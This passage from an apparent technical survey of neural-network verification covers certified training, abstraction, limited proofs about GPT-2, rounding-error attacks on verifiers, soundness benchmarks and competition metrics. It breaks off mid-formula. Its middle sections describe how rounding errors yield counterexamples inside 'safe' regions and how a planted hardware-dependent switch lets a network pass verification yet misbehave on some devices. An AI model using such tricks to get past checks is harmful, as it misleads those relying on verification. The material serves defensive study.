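*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the general case, with other constants and distances. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this kind of guarantee takes only one run of the network.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach to train image classifiers with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. The networks are built mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. At a radius of 1, their certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind.

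With pixel values between 0 and 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 equals changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, the same distance changes each value by about two-thirds of a grey level. The built-in limit also restricts what the network can learn by preventing it from giving very different scores to similar images, even when they belong to different classes.

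### Fewer unstable neurons and fewer weights

Training can also reduce the number of cases that branch and bound may have to consider. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the loss for each unstable neuron. If a neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

The product $lu$ is negative only if the limits are on opposite sides of zero, so the penalty is highest for neurons that are clearly unstable. It is 0 for limits of −1 and 1, and −0.83 for limits of 0.2 and 1. Xiao and colleagues reported that increasing the number of stable neurons made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the gains from removing weights. However, a stable neuron acts as a linear function within the region, so the network is less able to fit the data there.

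The reverse transformation makes a network harder to verify without changing its output. If a neuron is always on and its output is $z$, then for any constant $c$

$$z = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z).$$

If $c$ lies inside the range of $z$, both new neurons are unstable. ReluSplitter, a tool used for one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, makes existing instances harder by making stable neurons unstable. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how it computes its function, so training can make verification easier without necessarily reducing accuracy.

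Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that seem unimportant. This makes the linear programs smaller and, when neurons are removed, reduces the number of possible splits. But a proof about the pruned network does not by itself prove anything about the original. For example, if we prune neuron $a$ from the small network, the output becomes $-2b$, which is never above 0. Property B ("$y$ is below 0.4") is therefore true for the pruned network, although it is false for the original.

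The simplest solution is to deploy the pruned network, and then only its accuracy matters. Otherwise, the verifier has to bound the difference between the two networks. If their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$ in the region, a property that the pruned network satisfies with a margin of more than $\delta$ also holds for the original. Removing $a$ changes the output by up to 1, so the pruned network's output would have to stay below −0.6 to prove property B for the original this way, but it reaches 0.

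The same applies to retraining, including certified training. A proof about the new weights doesn't apply to the old ones, and any later fine-tuning requires a new proof.

### Merging neurons without losing the proof

A smaller network can also be a relaxation of the original, in which case any property proved for it holds for the original too. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz proposed such a method in 2020. The verifier merges neurons into a smaller "abstract" network whose output bounds the original's, then tries to prove the property for the abstract network. If it finds a counterexample, it runs the original network on the same input. If the original satisfies the property there, the counterexample was a false alarm, and the verifier undoes some of the merging and tries again.

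A later version, which Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, use, merges neurons with similar bounds and replaces them with an interval in the next layer's bias. For example, suppose

$$y = h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3,$$

where $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5, and both $h_2$ and $h_3$ lie between 0.9 and 1. The last two terms together contribute between $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$ and $2 - 0.9 = 1.1$. The abstract network keeps only $h_1$ and adds this interval, so its output is at most 1.6. This proves that the original output is below 1.7.

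If $h_2$ and $h_3$ are always equal, the true maximum is 1.5, but the verifier can't use the abstract network to prove that $y$ is below 1.55. It has to restore the merged neurons to get an answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a rule for restoring them in steps. Each refined network may merge only neurons that were already merged in the previous one, so its possible outputs always include the original network's and never go beyond the previous network's.

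Merging can therefore make verification slower or leave a property at "unknown", but it can't make a "safe" verdict wrong. It helps most when many neurons have nearly constant outputs, because each merge discards information about how those outputs depend on the input.

### Simplified transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify than the ReLU networks discussed so far. Their attention layers score how relevant each part of the input is to every other part by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

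Bounding each of these weights separately ignores the fact that they add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, where $s_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, $s_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5, and $s_3$ between 0.2 and 0.4. These bounds alone allow $s_2$ to be as large as $s_1$. But since the weights add up to 1, and $s_1$ is at least 0.5 and $s_3$ at least 0.2, $s_2$ can't exceed 0.3, so $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$ by at least 0.2.

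The vision transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP shows how much its designers, the α,β-CROWN team, simplified the networks to make verification possible.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Size of image patches | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Training | PGD | PGD with a small weight on interval bounds |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.78% | 62.21% |

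The designers kept the networks small, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the current input, so it needs a relaxation. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers, so it is linear and adds no error to the bounds. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances unproved in 2025, for pixel changes of at most one grey level.

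Researchers have also verified some properties of language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They asked whether it would still predict the same next token (a word or part of a word) after small changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens. When they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, they could show that the top prediction stayed the same in 45 of 50 cases. With the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could show this in only 20.

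These results have two limits. The changes are only 3% to 7% as large as the step to the nearest other token, so the region around an input contains no other text. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation and must bound the error this introduces. Zhang, Huang and colleagues have a formula for a guaranteed bound, but in these experiments they measured the error on samples and doubled it. They call the results sound and report that attacks found no counterexamples, but the doubled estimate could still be smaller than the true error, so the results are not strictly proofs.

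Zhang and colleagues verified a narrower property of a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, namely which token receives the most weight from an attention head in the second layer. They succeeded in 41% of cases, and attacks failed to change the top token in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

Other work verifies a component instead of the whole model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine small networks trained to imitate a language model's layers in a form people can interpret. They bound the difference between a layer and its imitation when synonyms replace words in the input. They build the input region for each layer from sampled inputs instead of propagating it through the earlier layers, because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. Adding bounds to the training loss reduced the proven bound on the difference for one GPT-2 layer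 by about 90%.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) covers classifiers that detect harmful requests to language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the proofs covered 80% of a statistical model of harmful inputs. The proofs do not establish that the language model itself behaves safely.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and proves several properties of the modified model over 1,280 prompts. The paper states that these proofs do not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

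Memory is another obstacle for large networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. Splitting the stored weights between two GPUs reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. Splitting the calculations as well halved peak memory, but in deeper networks this forced the verifier to use interval bounds for some layers, which made the final bounds far looser.

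### Proofs around test images

The most common way to simplify a property is to prove local robustness around a sample of test images instead of proving a property for all images. Certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images means that the verifier proved robustness for about 6,600 of them. If new images come from the same source, the share the verifier can certify should be within about one percentage point of 66%. However, proving robustness for any particular new image requires running the verifier on it.

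The test regions cover almost none of the input space. At a radius of 2/255, each region spans at most 4/255 of the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so all 10,000 regions together make up less than one part in $10^{5539}$ of the space. Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, so the problem is smaller than the fraction suggests, but many realistic images also lie outside the regions.

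Almost any network can look robust if the region being verified is small enough. The MetaRoom benchmark tests image classifiers for indoor robots against camera movements, which are a more realistic threat than arbitrary pixel changes. But the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres, and the rotations as small as 0.00025 degrees. It would take 50,000 of the smallest regions, placed end to end, to cover one metre in a straight line.

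MetaRoom's regions are also wider than necessary because they let all 5,376 pixel values vary independently, each between its lowest and highest value during the camera movement. The resulting box contains every image the camera could see, along with many it couldn't. A proof over the box is still sound, but the extra images can cause violations that no camera movement would produce.

### Distances in place of human judgement

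Local robustness uses closeness in pixel values as a proxy for whether a person would see the same thing, but the two can differ greatly. For example, moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right makes no difference to a reader, but it changes pixels along the edges from black to white, which is far outside any radius in the table of certified networks.

Some benchmarks use a second neural network to describe realistic changes to an input. In one from the Marabou team, a generator produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier as a single network. This comes closer to what a person would accept as the same digit, but the proof covers only the distortions the generator has learned to produce.

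For text, the safeNLP benchmark creates variations of a sentence that keep its meaning, for example by changing characters or words. A language model converts each variation into 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing all of them becomes the input region. The verifier checks whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A rephrasing that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and the verification doesn't cover the language model.

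### Properties of a whole input space

When a network has only a few inputs with a clear physical meaning, verifiers can prove much broader claims. The properties of the five-input ACAS Xu networks, for example, cover wide ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. In early work, checking some of them took days or never finished, while the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each instance.

The cersyve benchmark covers every state that a controlled system can be in. Each network contains the controller, a model of how the system moves, and a safety certificate that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the marked set. Together, these guarantee that a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, provided that the model of its movements is accurate.

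These systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. With so few inputs, the verifier can split the whole input space into small boxes, which is infeasible for images.

An image generator can reduce the number of inputs for networks that process images. The LinearizeNN benchmark includes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image generator feeds the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover whole ranges of positions and headings. However, the proof applies only to images from the generator, and a real camera may produce different ones.

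A classifier that uses more than one label can't be locally robust at every input, because a tiny change near the boundary between classes alters the label. Researchers who want to verify robustness over all inputs therefore have to weaken the requirement, for example by applying it only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. The verifier also has to compare the network's outputs on two inputs at once, which doubles the number of variables. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops a relaxation for this problem. Since 2026, the VNN-COMP format has let users state properties that involve several runs of the same network.

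### Local robustness and safety in use

Local robustness arguably has little to do with whether a system is safe. A robustness proof might cover changing every pixel by two grey levels, but a self-driving car is more likely to fail because of fog, an unusual vehicle or a badly placed sign, which the proof does not cover. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* noted in 2021 that most research on verifying neural networks had focused on local robustness for images. Much of the field's apparent progress may therefore have been on a question of limited practical importance.

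Defenders can reply that a network that fails even a local robustness test has a definite defect, since a change too small for a person to notice alters its answer. Local robustness is one of the few requirements for image classifiers that anyone can state precisely, and the same bounds and search methods work for other properties. VNN-COMP now includes problems from power grids, database systems and aircraft maintenance. If a proof takes only as much computation as one or two runs of the network, as with interval bounds or built-in limits on how fast the output can change, a system can check each new input as it arrives and switch to a backup when the proof fails.

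This reply is a better reason to do the research than to call a certified classifier safe. A runtime check can warn that a small change to the input might alter the answer, but it can't detect when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar scene. For safety in use, properties of the whole system are more relevant. Akinwande and colleagues state two such properties for a machine controlled by a neural network: from every permitted starting state, it must reach its goal, and it must never enter an unsafe state on the way. Proving these properties requires analyzing the network and the machine's physics together over many time steps, and the researchers describe scalability as the central obstacle.

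## Rounding errors and software bugs in verifiers

The proofs that relaxations and branch and bound are sound assume exact arithmetic, an assumption that verification papers rarely discuss. In practice, the verifier and the network both run on computers that round the result of almost every calculation. Rounding errors can make a "safe" verdict wrong even if the method is sound in theory, and so can programming mistakes.

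### How rounding changes a sum

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven digits, and double precision about sixteen. Take the sum

$$100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

The exact answer is 1. In single precision, the numbers a computer can store near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and working from left to right gives 0. Subtracting the large numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1.

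A neuron can add up thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the processor and the software library. The order affects rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on two computers. If a property holds by only a very small margin, this difference can turn a correct output into a violation.

### Counterexamples that come from rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can exploit these errors. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the commercial solver Gurobi. Their attack had three steps:

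1. Darken a test image until it is only just robust. MIPVerify still reports "safe" for this image, but no longer does so if its brightness falls by another ten-millionth of the original.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the region where the margin is almost zero.
3. Add random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to small patches of this input, and keep those that lower the margin, until the network returns the wrong class.

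The random changes work because rounding errors vary irregularly from one input to the next. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to one-millionth, the output fluctuated. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the output would have changed linearly with the pixel's value.

They attacked five PyTorch implementations of the same convolutional layers, using 32 images from each collection. The table shows how many images had a counterexample inside a region that MIPVerify had declared safe.

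| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. In 18 cases, the input from the second step was already a counterexample, before any random changes.

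The researchers deliberately chose images at the edge of robustness, so these results do not mean that a quarter of ordinary "safe" verdicts are wrong. Looser bounds also prevented some false verdicts by accident. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false verdicts on those.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two class scores, $u$ and $10^{-7}$, where $u$ is the output of a ReLU whose input never exceeds zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that this neuron always stays off and therefore that the second class always wins. But on all five implementations, they found inputs for which rounding errors pushed $u$ above $10^{-7}$, so the first class won. Multiplying both scores by ten million makes them look ordinary, and an attacker can hide this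 factor by spreading it over several layers.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks for which a complete verifier calculated the wrong robustness because of rounding errors in its solver. If the solver loses the 1 in the sum above, for example, it analyses a network without that term, even if the real network computes the term correctly.

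### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can be misled, because it proves a property of the exact network while the user runs a rounded version. Suppose somebody adds a term to the small network:

$$y = a - 2b + (1 - s), \qquad s = 100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

In both exact arithmetic and double precision, $s$ is 1, so the extra term is zero and property A ("$y$ is below 0.6") still holds. On a device that uses single precision and adds from left to right, $s$ is 0, so every output rises by 1 and the highest becomes 1.5.

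The extra term acts as a hidden switch that depends on the hardware and software. An attacker could use it to make a classifier swap two classes on a particular device. The network would pass verification, as well as tests on a double-precision workstation. A verifier has to model the arithmetic of the device that will run the network to detect the switch.

### Outward rounding and other remedies

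The usual remedy for rounding errors in the verifier is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For the sum above, this gives a range of 0 to 8 in single precision. The range is very wide, but it is valid because it includes the exact answer and both rounded answers.

The main cost of outward rounding is looser bounds. When a computer adds $n$ terms $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ in any order, the rounding error is at most about

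$$n\,\mathrm{u}\,\sum_i |t_i|,$$

where $\mathrm{u}$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision and $10^{-16}$ in double precision. For 1,000 terms of size 1, the limit is 0.06 in single precision, which could easily turn a provable property into an "unknown". In double precision it is only $10^{-10}$, but many graphics processors are much slower in this format. Linear bounds also take up to twice the memory if the verifier stores a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient instead of a single number.

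Few verifiers account for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard mention some incomplete verifiers that do, including DeepPoly. Ladner and colleagues list floating-point soundness as a feature of PyRAT, but only for calculations on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in VNN-COMP 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 verdicts.

With outward rounding, a verifier's guarantee applies to the deployed network only if the verifier's error bounds match the way that network computes. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise number format can invalidate the guarantee. They recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover.

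Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than needed, such as a radius of 0.1 to claim 0.09999, does not reliably guard against rounding errors. The network's design can magnify these errors by any factor, so no fixed safety margin is always enough. Solvers that calculate with exact fractions would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but the deployed network would still round.

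A more complete solution is to restrict the network to numbers for which rounding errors can be corrected. Suppose every neuron output and every weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each exact weighted sum, including its bias, is then a multiple of 1/256. If the computer's error is always below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact result, and every device produces the same output. The restriction changes the network, however, and may make it less accurate.

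### Planting counterexamples to expose bugs

Bugs can cause much larger errors than rounding, but they are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported "safe" on every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's verdicts later proved unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for bugs using networks trained to have known counterexamples that attacks tend to miss. A verifier that reports "safe" on such an instance must have a bug. The benchmark contains 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

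For each network, the researchers generated 20 random points with random labels and drew a box around each point. In ten boxes, they chose an input near a corner and trained the network to misclassify it. They also trained the network to resist PGD attacks in all 20 boxes. They planted no counterexample in the other ten, so a developer cannot assume that every instance is unsafe.

These two training goals conflict, because training the network to resist attacks tends to remove the planted counterexamples. The researchers therefore made two changes to ordinary training. They stopped increasing the wrong class's lead at a counterexample once that lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. They also trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds instead of only the latest. When they trained on only the latest attacks, none of the counterexamples in their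 comparison stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to find the planted counterexamples with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples. The counterexamples lie in very small pockets; in one network, they were on average 0.00026 away from the nearest correctly classified input, in a region with a radius of 0.5.

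The researchers tested four verifiers on these 206 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The table shows every network on which a tool gave a false "safe" verdict. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the first number is for splitting neurons and the second for splitting inputs.

| Network | Radius | Inputs | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
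| Average pooling | 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "safe" verdicts. But neither could handle the vision transformers, and neither proved any of the ordinary instances for the average-pooling networks. They may have avoided errors on those networks only because they reached no verdict.

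The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces groups of neighbouring values with their averages. The kernel size is the size of each group, and the stride is the distance from one group to the next. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal in every case and gave no warning when they were not.

Suppose an average-pooling layer has five input neurons, a kernel size of 2 and a stride of 3. It averages neurons 1 and 2, then neurons 4 and 5. A verifier that mistakenly uses a stride of 2 averages neurons 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5, so it ignores neuron 5 and computes bounds for a different network. If only neuron 5 can be nonzero, the verifier wrongly reports that the second average is always zero.

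The developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool interacts with Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have serious bugs. To measure the benchmark's sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues deliberately added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran the altered verifiers on four of the convolutional networks. When they shrank the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons by a fixed percentage, the first false "safe" verdict appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network. They also made the verifiers discard subproblems at random, and the first false verdict appeared only when 38% to 45% were discarded. The benchmark could therefore miss a bug that makes bounds 10% too narrow.

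### Why agreement between tools can mislead

VNN-COMP relies on disagreements between tools to reveal errors, but tools that share code can make the same mistake. When α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both split neurons, they gave a false "safe" verdict on the same ten of the 20 average-pooling instances.

Suppose two verifiers each wrongly report "safe" on 1% of unsafe instances. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 in 10,000 unsafe instances. If the errors all come from a library they share, both are wrong on the same 1 in 100, so the second verifier catches none of the first one's errors.

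Verifiers often share code. SuperSimple, the minimal tool in VNN-COMP 2026, also uses auto_LiRPA, and six of the 13 tools in that competition use or can use Gurobi. Agreement between tools is more convincing when they compute their bounds with different methods and separate code.

AI coding tools have made it easier to write a separate verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck, which finished second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. However, a language model may have been trained on the code of existing verifiers and could repeat their mistakes.

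A verifier can also check its own bounds. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds it calculated. If a value falls outside them by more than rounding can explain, the bounds must be wrong. This test could have caught the pooling bug without a planted counterexample, because any sample input that produced an average outside the bounds would have exposed it.

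### Instances with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses logic formulas to create instances with known answers. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The correct verdict is "unsafe" for the half of the networks whose formulas have a solution, and "safe" for the rest.

The networks use a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof, with a second output that rules out inputs other than 0 and 1.

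Unlike SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU also includes instances that the designer knows are safe. It can therefore reveal a verifier that never proves anything, as well as one that claims to prove false properties. But it covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it could not have revealed the bugs involving average pooling or vision transformers. The competition's general rule is still to settle disagreements by checking counterexamples, but the organisers say they will explore using known answers instead.

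### Judging borderline counterexamples

Rounding also affects "unsafe" verdicts. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers discovered that some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another, a problem Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier competitions. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice of tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the ranking.

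A tolerance can make two contradictory verdicts look correct. The small network never outputs more than 0.5, so the property "$y$ is at most 0.5" is true. But at $x = 0.5$ the output is exactly 0.5, which counts as a counterexample if the organisers accept outputs within $10^{-6}$ of violating the property. One tool could then prove the property while another receives credit for a counterexample.

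A tolerance on the input causes a similar problem. If the region ends at $x = 0.3$, the output inside it is at most 0.3. An input of 0.3000005 gives a higher output, but it lies outside the region, so its output is irrelevant to the property.

For 2026, the organisers therefore require the input to lie exactly within the region. They run the network on it with a fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime, on a CPU, and judge the output as follows:

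| Output in the organisers' run | Credit for "unsafe" | Effect on tools that reported "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | full points | their verdict is incorrect |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | full points | none |
| Misses by more than 0.0001 | none, and a penalty | none |

Under this rule, a tool that returns $x = 0.5$ in the example still gets full points, but the tool that proved the property loses none. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed software makes results reproducible, but it rounds, so a different version or processor could still change the verdict on a borderline input.

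### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers support a "safe" verdict with a written proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such a proof for property A on the small network would assume that a counterexample exists, so that $y$ is at least 0.6, and show that this is impossible in every case:

| Case | What holds in this case | What a counterexample would need |
|---|---|---|
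| $a$ off | $y = -2b \le 0$ | $y \ge 0.6$ |
| $a$ on, $b$ off | $y = x$ and $x \le 0.5$ | $x \ge 0.6$ |
| $a$ on, $b$ on | $y = 1 - x$ and $x \ge 0.5$ | $x \le 0.4$ |

In a larger network, a contradiction may involve hundreds of inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, if no input satisfies all of them, there are nonnegative multipliers that combine them into a plainly false statement. For the second case, both multipliers are 1:

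$$1 \cdot (0.5 - x) + 1 \cdot (x - 0.6) \ge 0 \quad\text{becomes}\quad -0.1 \ge 0.$$

The verifier has to search for the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. It can do this arithmetic with exact fractions. If rounding errors have made the multipliers slightly wrong, the checker either still finds a contradiction or rejects the proof, so the errors cannot lead to a false "safe" verdict.

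The proof grows with the number of cases and neurons. If each case needs one multiplier per neuron, a search that closes 50,000 cases on a 1,000-neuron network produces 50 million numbers, or 400 MB in double precision. Exact fractions also take longer to process than floating-point numbers. Merging neurons can shorten the search, but the proof must then also show that the merged network covers everything the original can do. Elboher, Isac and colleagues developed a method for proving this separately.

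Proofs are not yet a standard part of verification. Zhou and colleagues point out that a proof-producing verifier can justify its own verdicts but cannot be used to test tools that produce no proofs. VNN-COMP 2026 did not require proofs of "safe" verdicts, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

The checker must also read the network correctly. If it took its inequalities from the faulty version of auto_LiRPA, it could accept a valid proof about the wrong pooling layer. Reading the network file with separate code would avoid that error. A proof in exact arithmetic still would not cover the hidden switch in the modified small network, because the switch appears only when a device rounds.

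## Measuring what a shortcut gains and what it loses

A shortcut can save time, leave more instances unsolved, narrow the claim being proved or make "safe" verdicts unreliable, and no single number measures all four effects. Running times and search-tree sizes measure the effect on speed, the number of solved instances shows how many answers the verifier still gives, and the number of incorrect verdicts gives some idea of how far to trust the others. None of the usual measures shows how narrow a claim is, because a proof about changes to one pixel and a proof about changes to the whole image each count as one solved instance.

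### Solved instances and the time limit

Researchers most often report how many instances a verifier solves within a time limit, and the limit can determine which verifier looks best. For the VGG16 benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues list each tool's running time on all 18 instances. The table uses these times to show how many instances each tool would have solved with shorter limits, assuming the limit didn't change how the tool ran.

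| Time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 to 1,000 seconds | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The competition's limit | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

α,β-CROWN would seem to be the only usable tool with a 30-second limit, but all four tools would tie with a two-minute limit.

A cactus plot shows how the number of instances each tool solves grows with the time allowed, so nobody has to choose a single time limit. Each column of the table gives a few points on one tool's curve. The plot doesn't show which instances a tool solved, so two tools with identical curves may have solved entirely different ones. A user would then gain a lot by running both.

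A plot that includes wrong verdicts can also make a bad tool look fast. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has a 900-second time limit, nearly all incorrect verdicts came in the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the full 900.

### Averages and timeouts

A tool's average time per solved problem can rise because the tool has improved. In one of the lookahead experiments, Davis and colleagues ran Marabou on 120 problems from computer systems. Adding lookahead to Marabou's own splitting rule raised the number of solved problems from 82 to 94 and the average time per solved problem from 149.9 to 238.1 seconds. The average probably rose because the additional problems were hard, and the average without lookahead leaves them out.

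A penalised average includes the unsolved instances by pretending that each took $k$ times the limit $T$. For $N$ instances, of which $U$ are unsolved, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{solved}} t_i + k\,T\,U\Big),$$

where $t_i$ is the time for a solved instance. With the limit of 1,800 seconds in this experiment, lookahead now comes out ahead:

| Penalty factor $k$ | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Reduction |
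|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 672 s | 577 s | 14% |
| 2 | 1,242 s | 967 s | 22% |
| 10 | 5,802 s | 4,087 s | 30% |

The size of the improvement depends on $k$, which the researcher chooses. With a large $k$, the unsolved instances dominate, and the average gives little information beyond the number of solved instances.

### Tree size and tightness

The number of subproblems in a branch-and-bound tree depends less on the processor than running time does, so it is easier to compare between papers. But it doesn't reflect how long each subproblem takes. On one network, the guided splitting rule needed about 200 times fewer branches than BaBSR but saved less than three seconds per instance.

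Timeouts distort this measure too. If a run times out after 50,000 subproblems, nobody knows how many the complete tree would have had. A faster computer might get through 100,000 in the same time, so a larger count on an unsolved instance can be a good sign.

Papers about relaxations often report tightness, the distance between a bound and the true value. In the small network, the interval bound on $y$ is 1, the best linear bound is 0.75 and the true maximum is 0.5. The linear bound removes half the error, but neither bound proves property A ("$y$ is below 0.6"). Lowering a bound from 0.61 to 0.59 would remove far less error, yet it would prove the property. Average tightness is therefore a poor predictor of how many more properties a verifier can prove. Inside branch and bound, a verifier may solve more instances with a looser bound that takes a tenth of the time to compute than with a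 tighter one.

### What timeouts do to certified accuracy

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. A faster verifier or a longer time limit can raise it without any change to the weights. In their work on certified training, Kaulen and colleagues note that earlier papers used different verifiers, Oval and MN-BaB. Small differences between published figures may therefore not come from the training.

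Verification can leave many images undecided, as it did for the six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP's Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The true share of images that a network classifies correctly and robustly is at least the share proved and at most that share plus the share that timed out.

| Images and radius | Network | Proved | Proved plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
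| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 32.36% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the standard network's whole range lies inside the wide network's. Suppose that a share $s$ of the timeouts is robust for both networks. The wide network is then the more robust of the two if

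$$60.28 + 14.33\,s \;>\; 66.04 + 6.58\,s,$$

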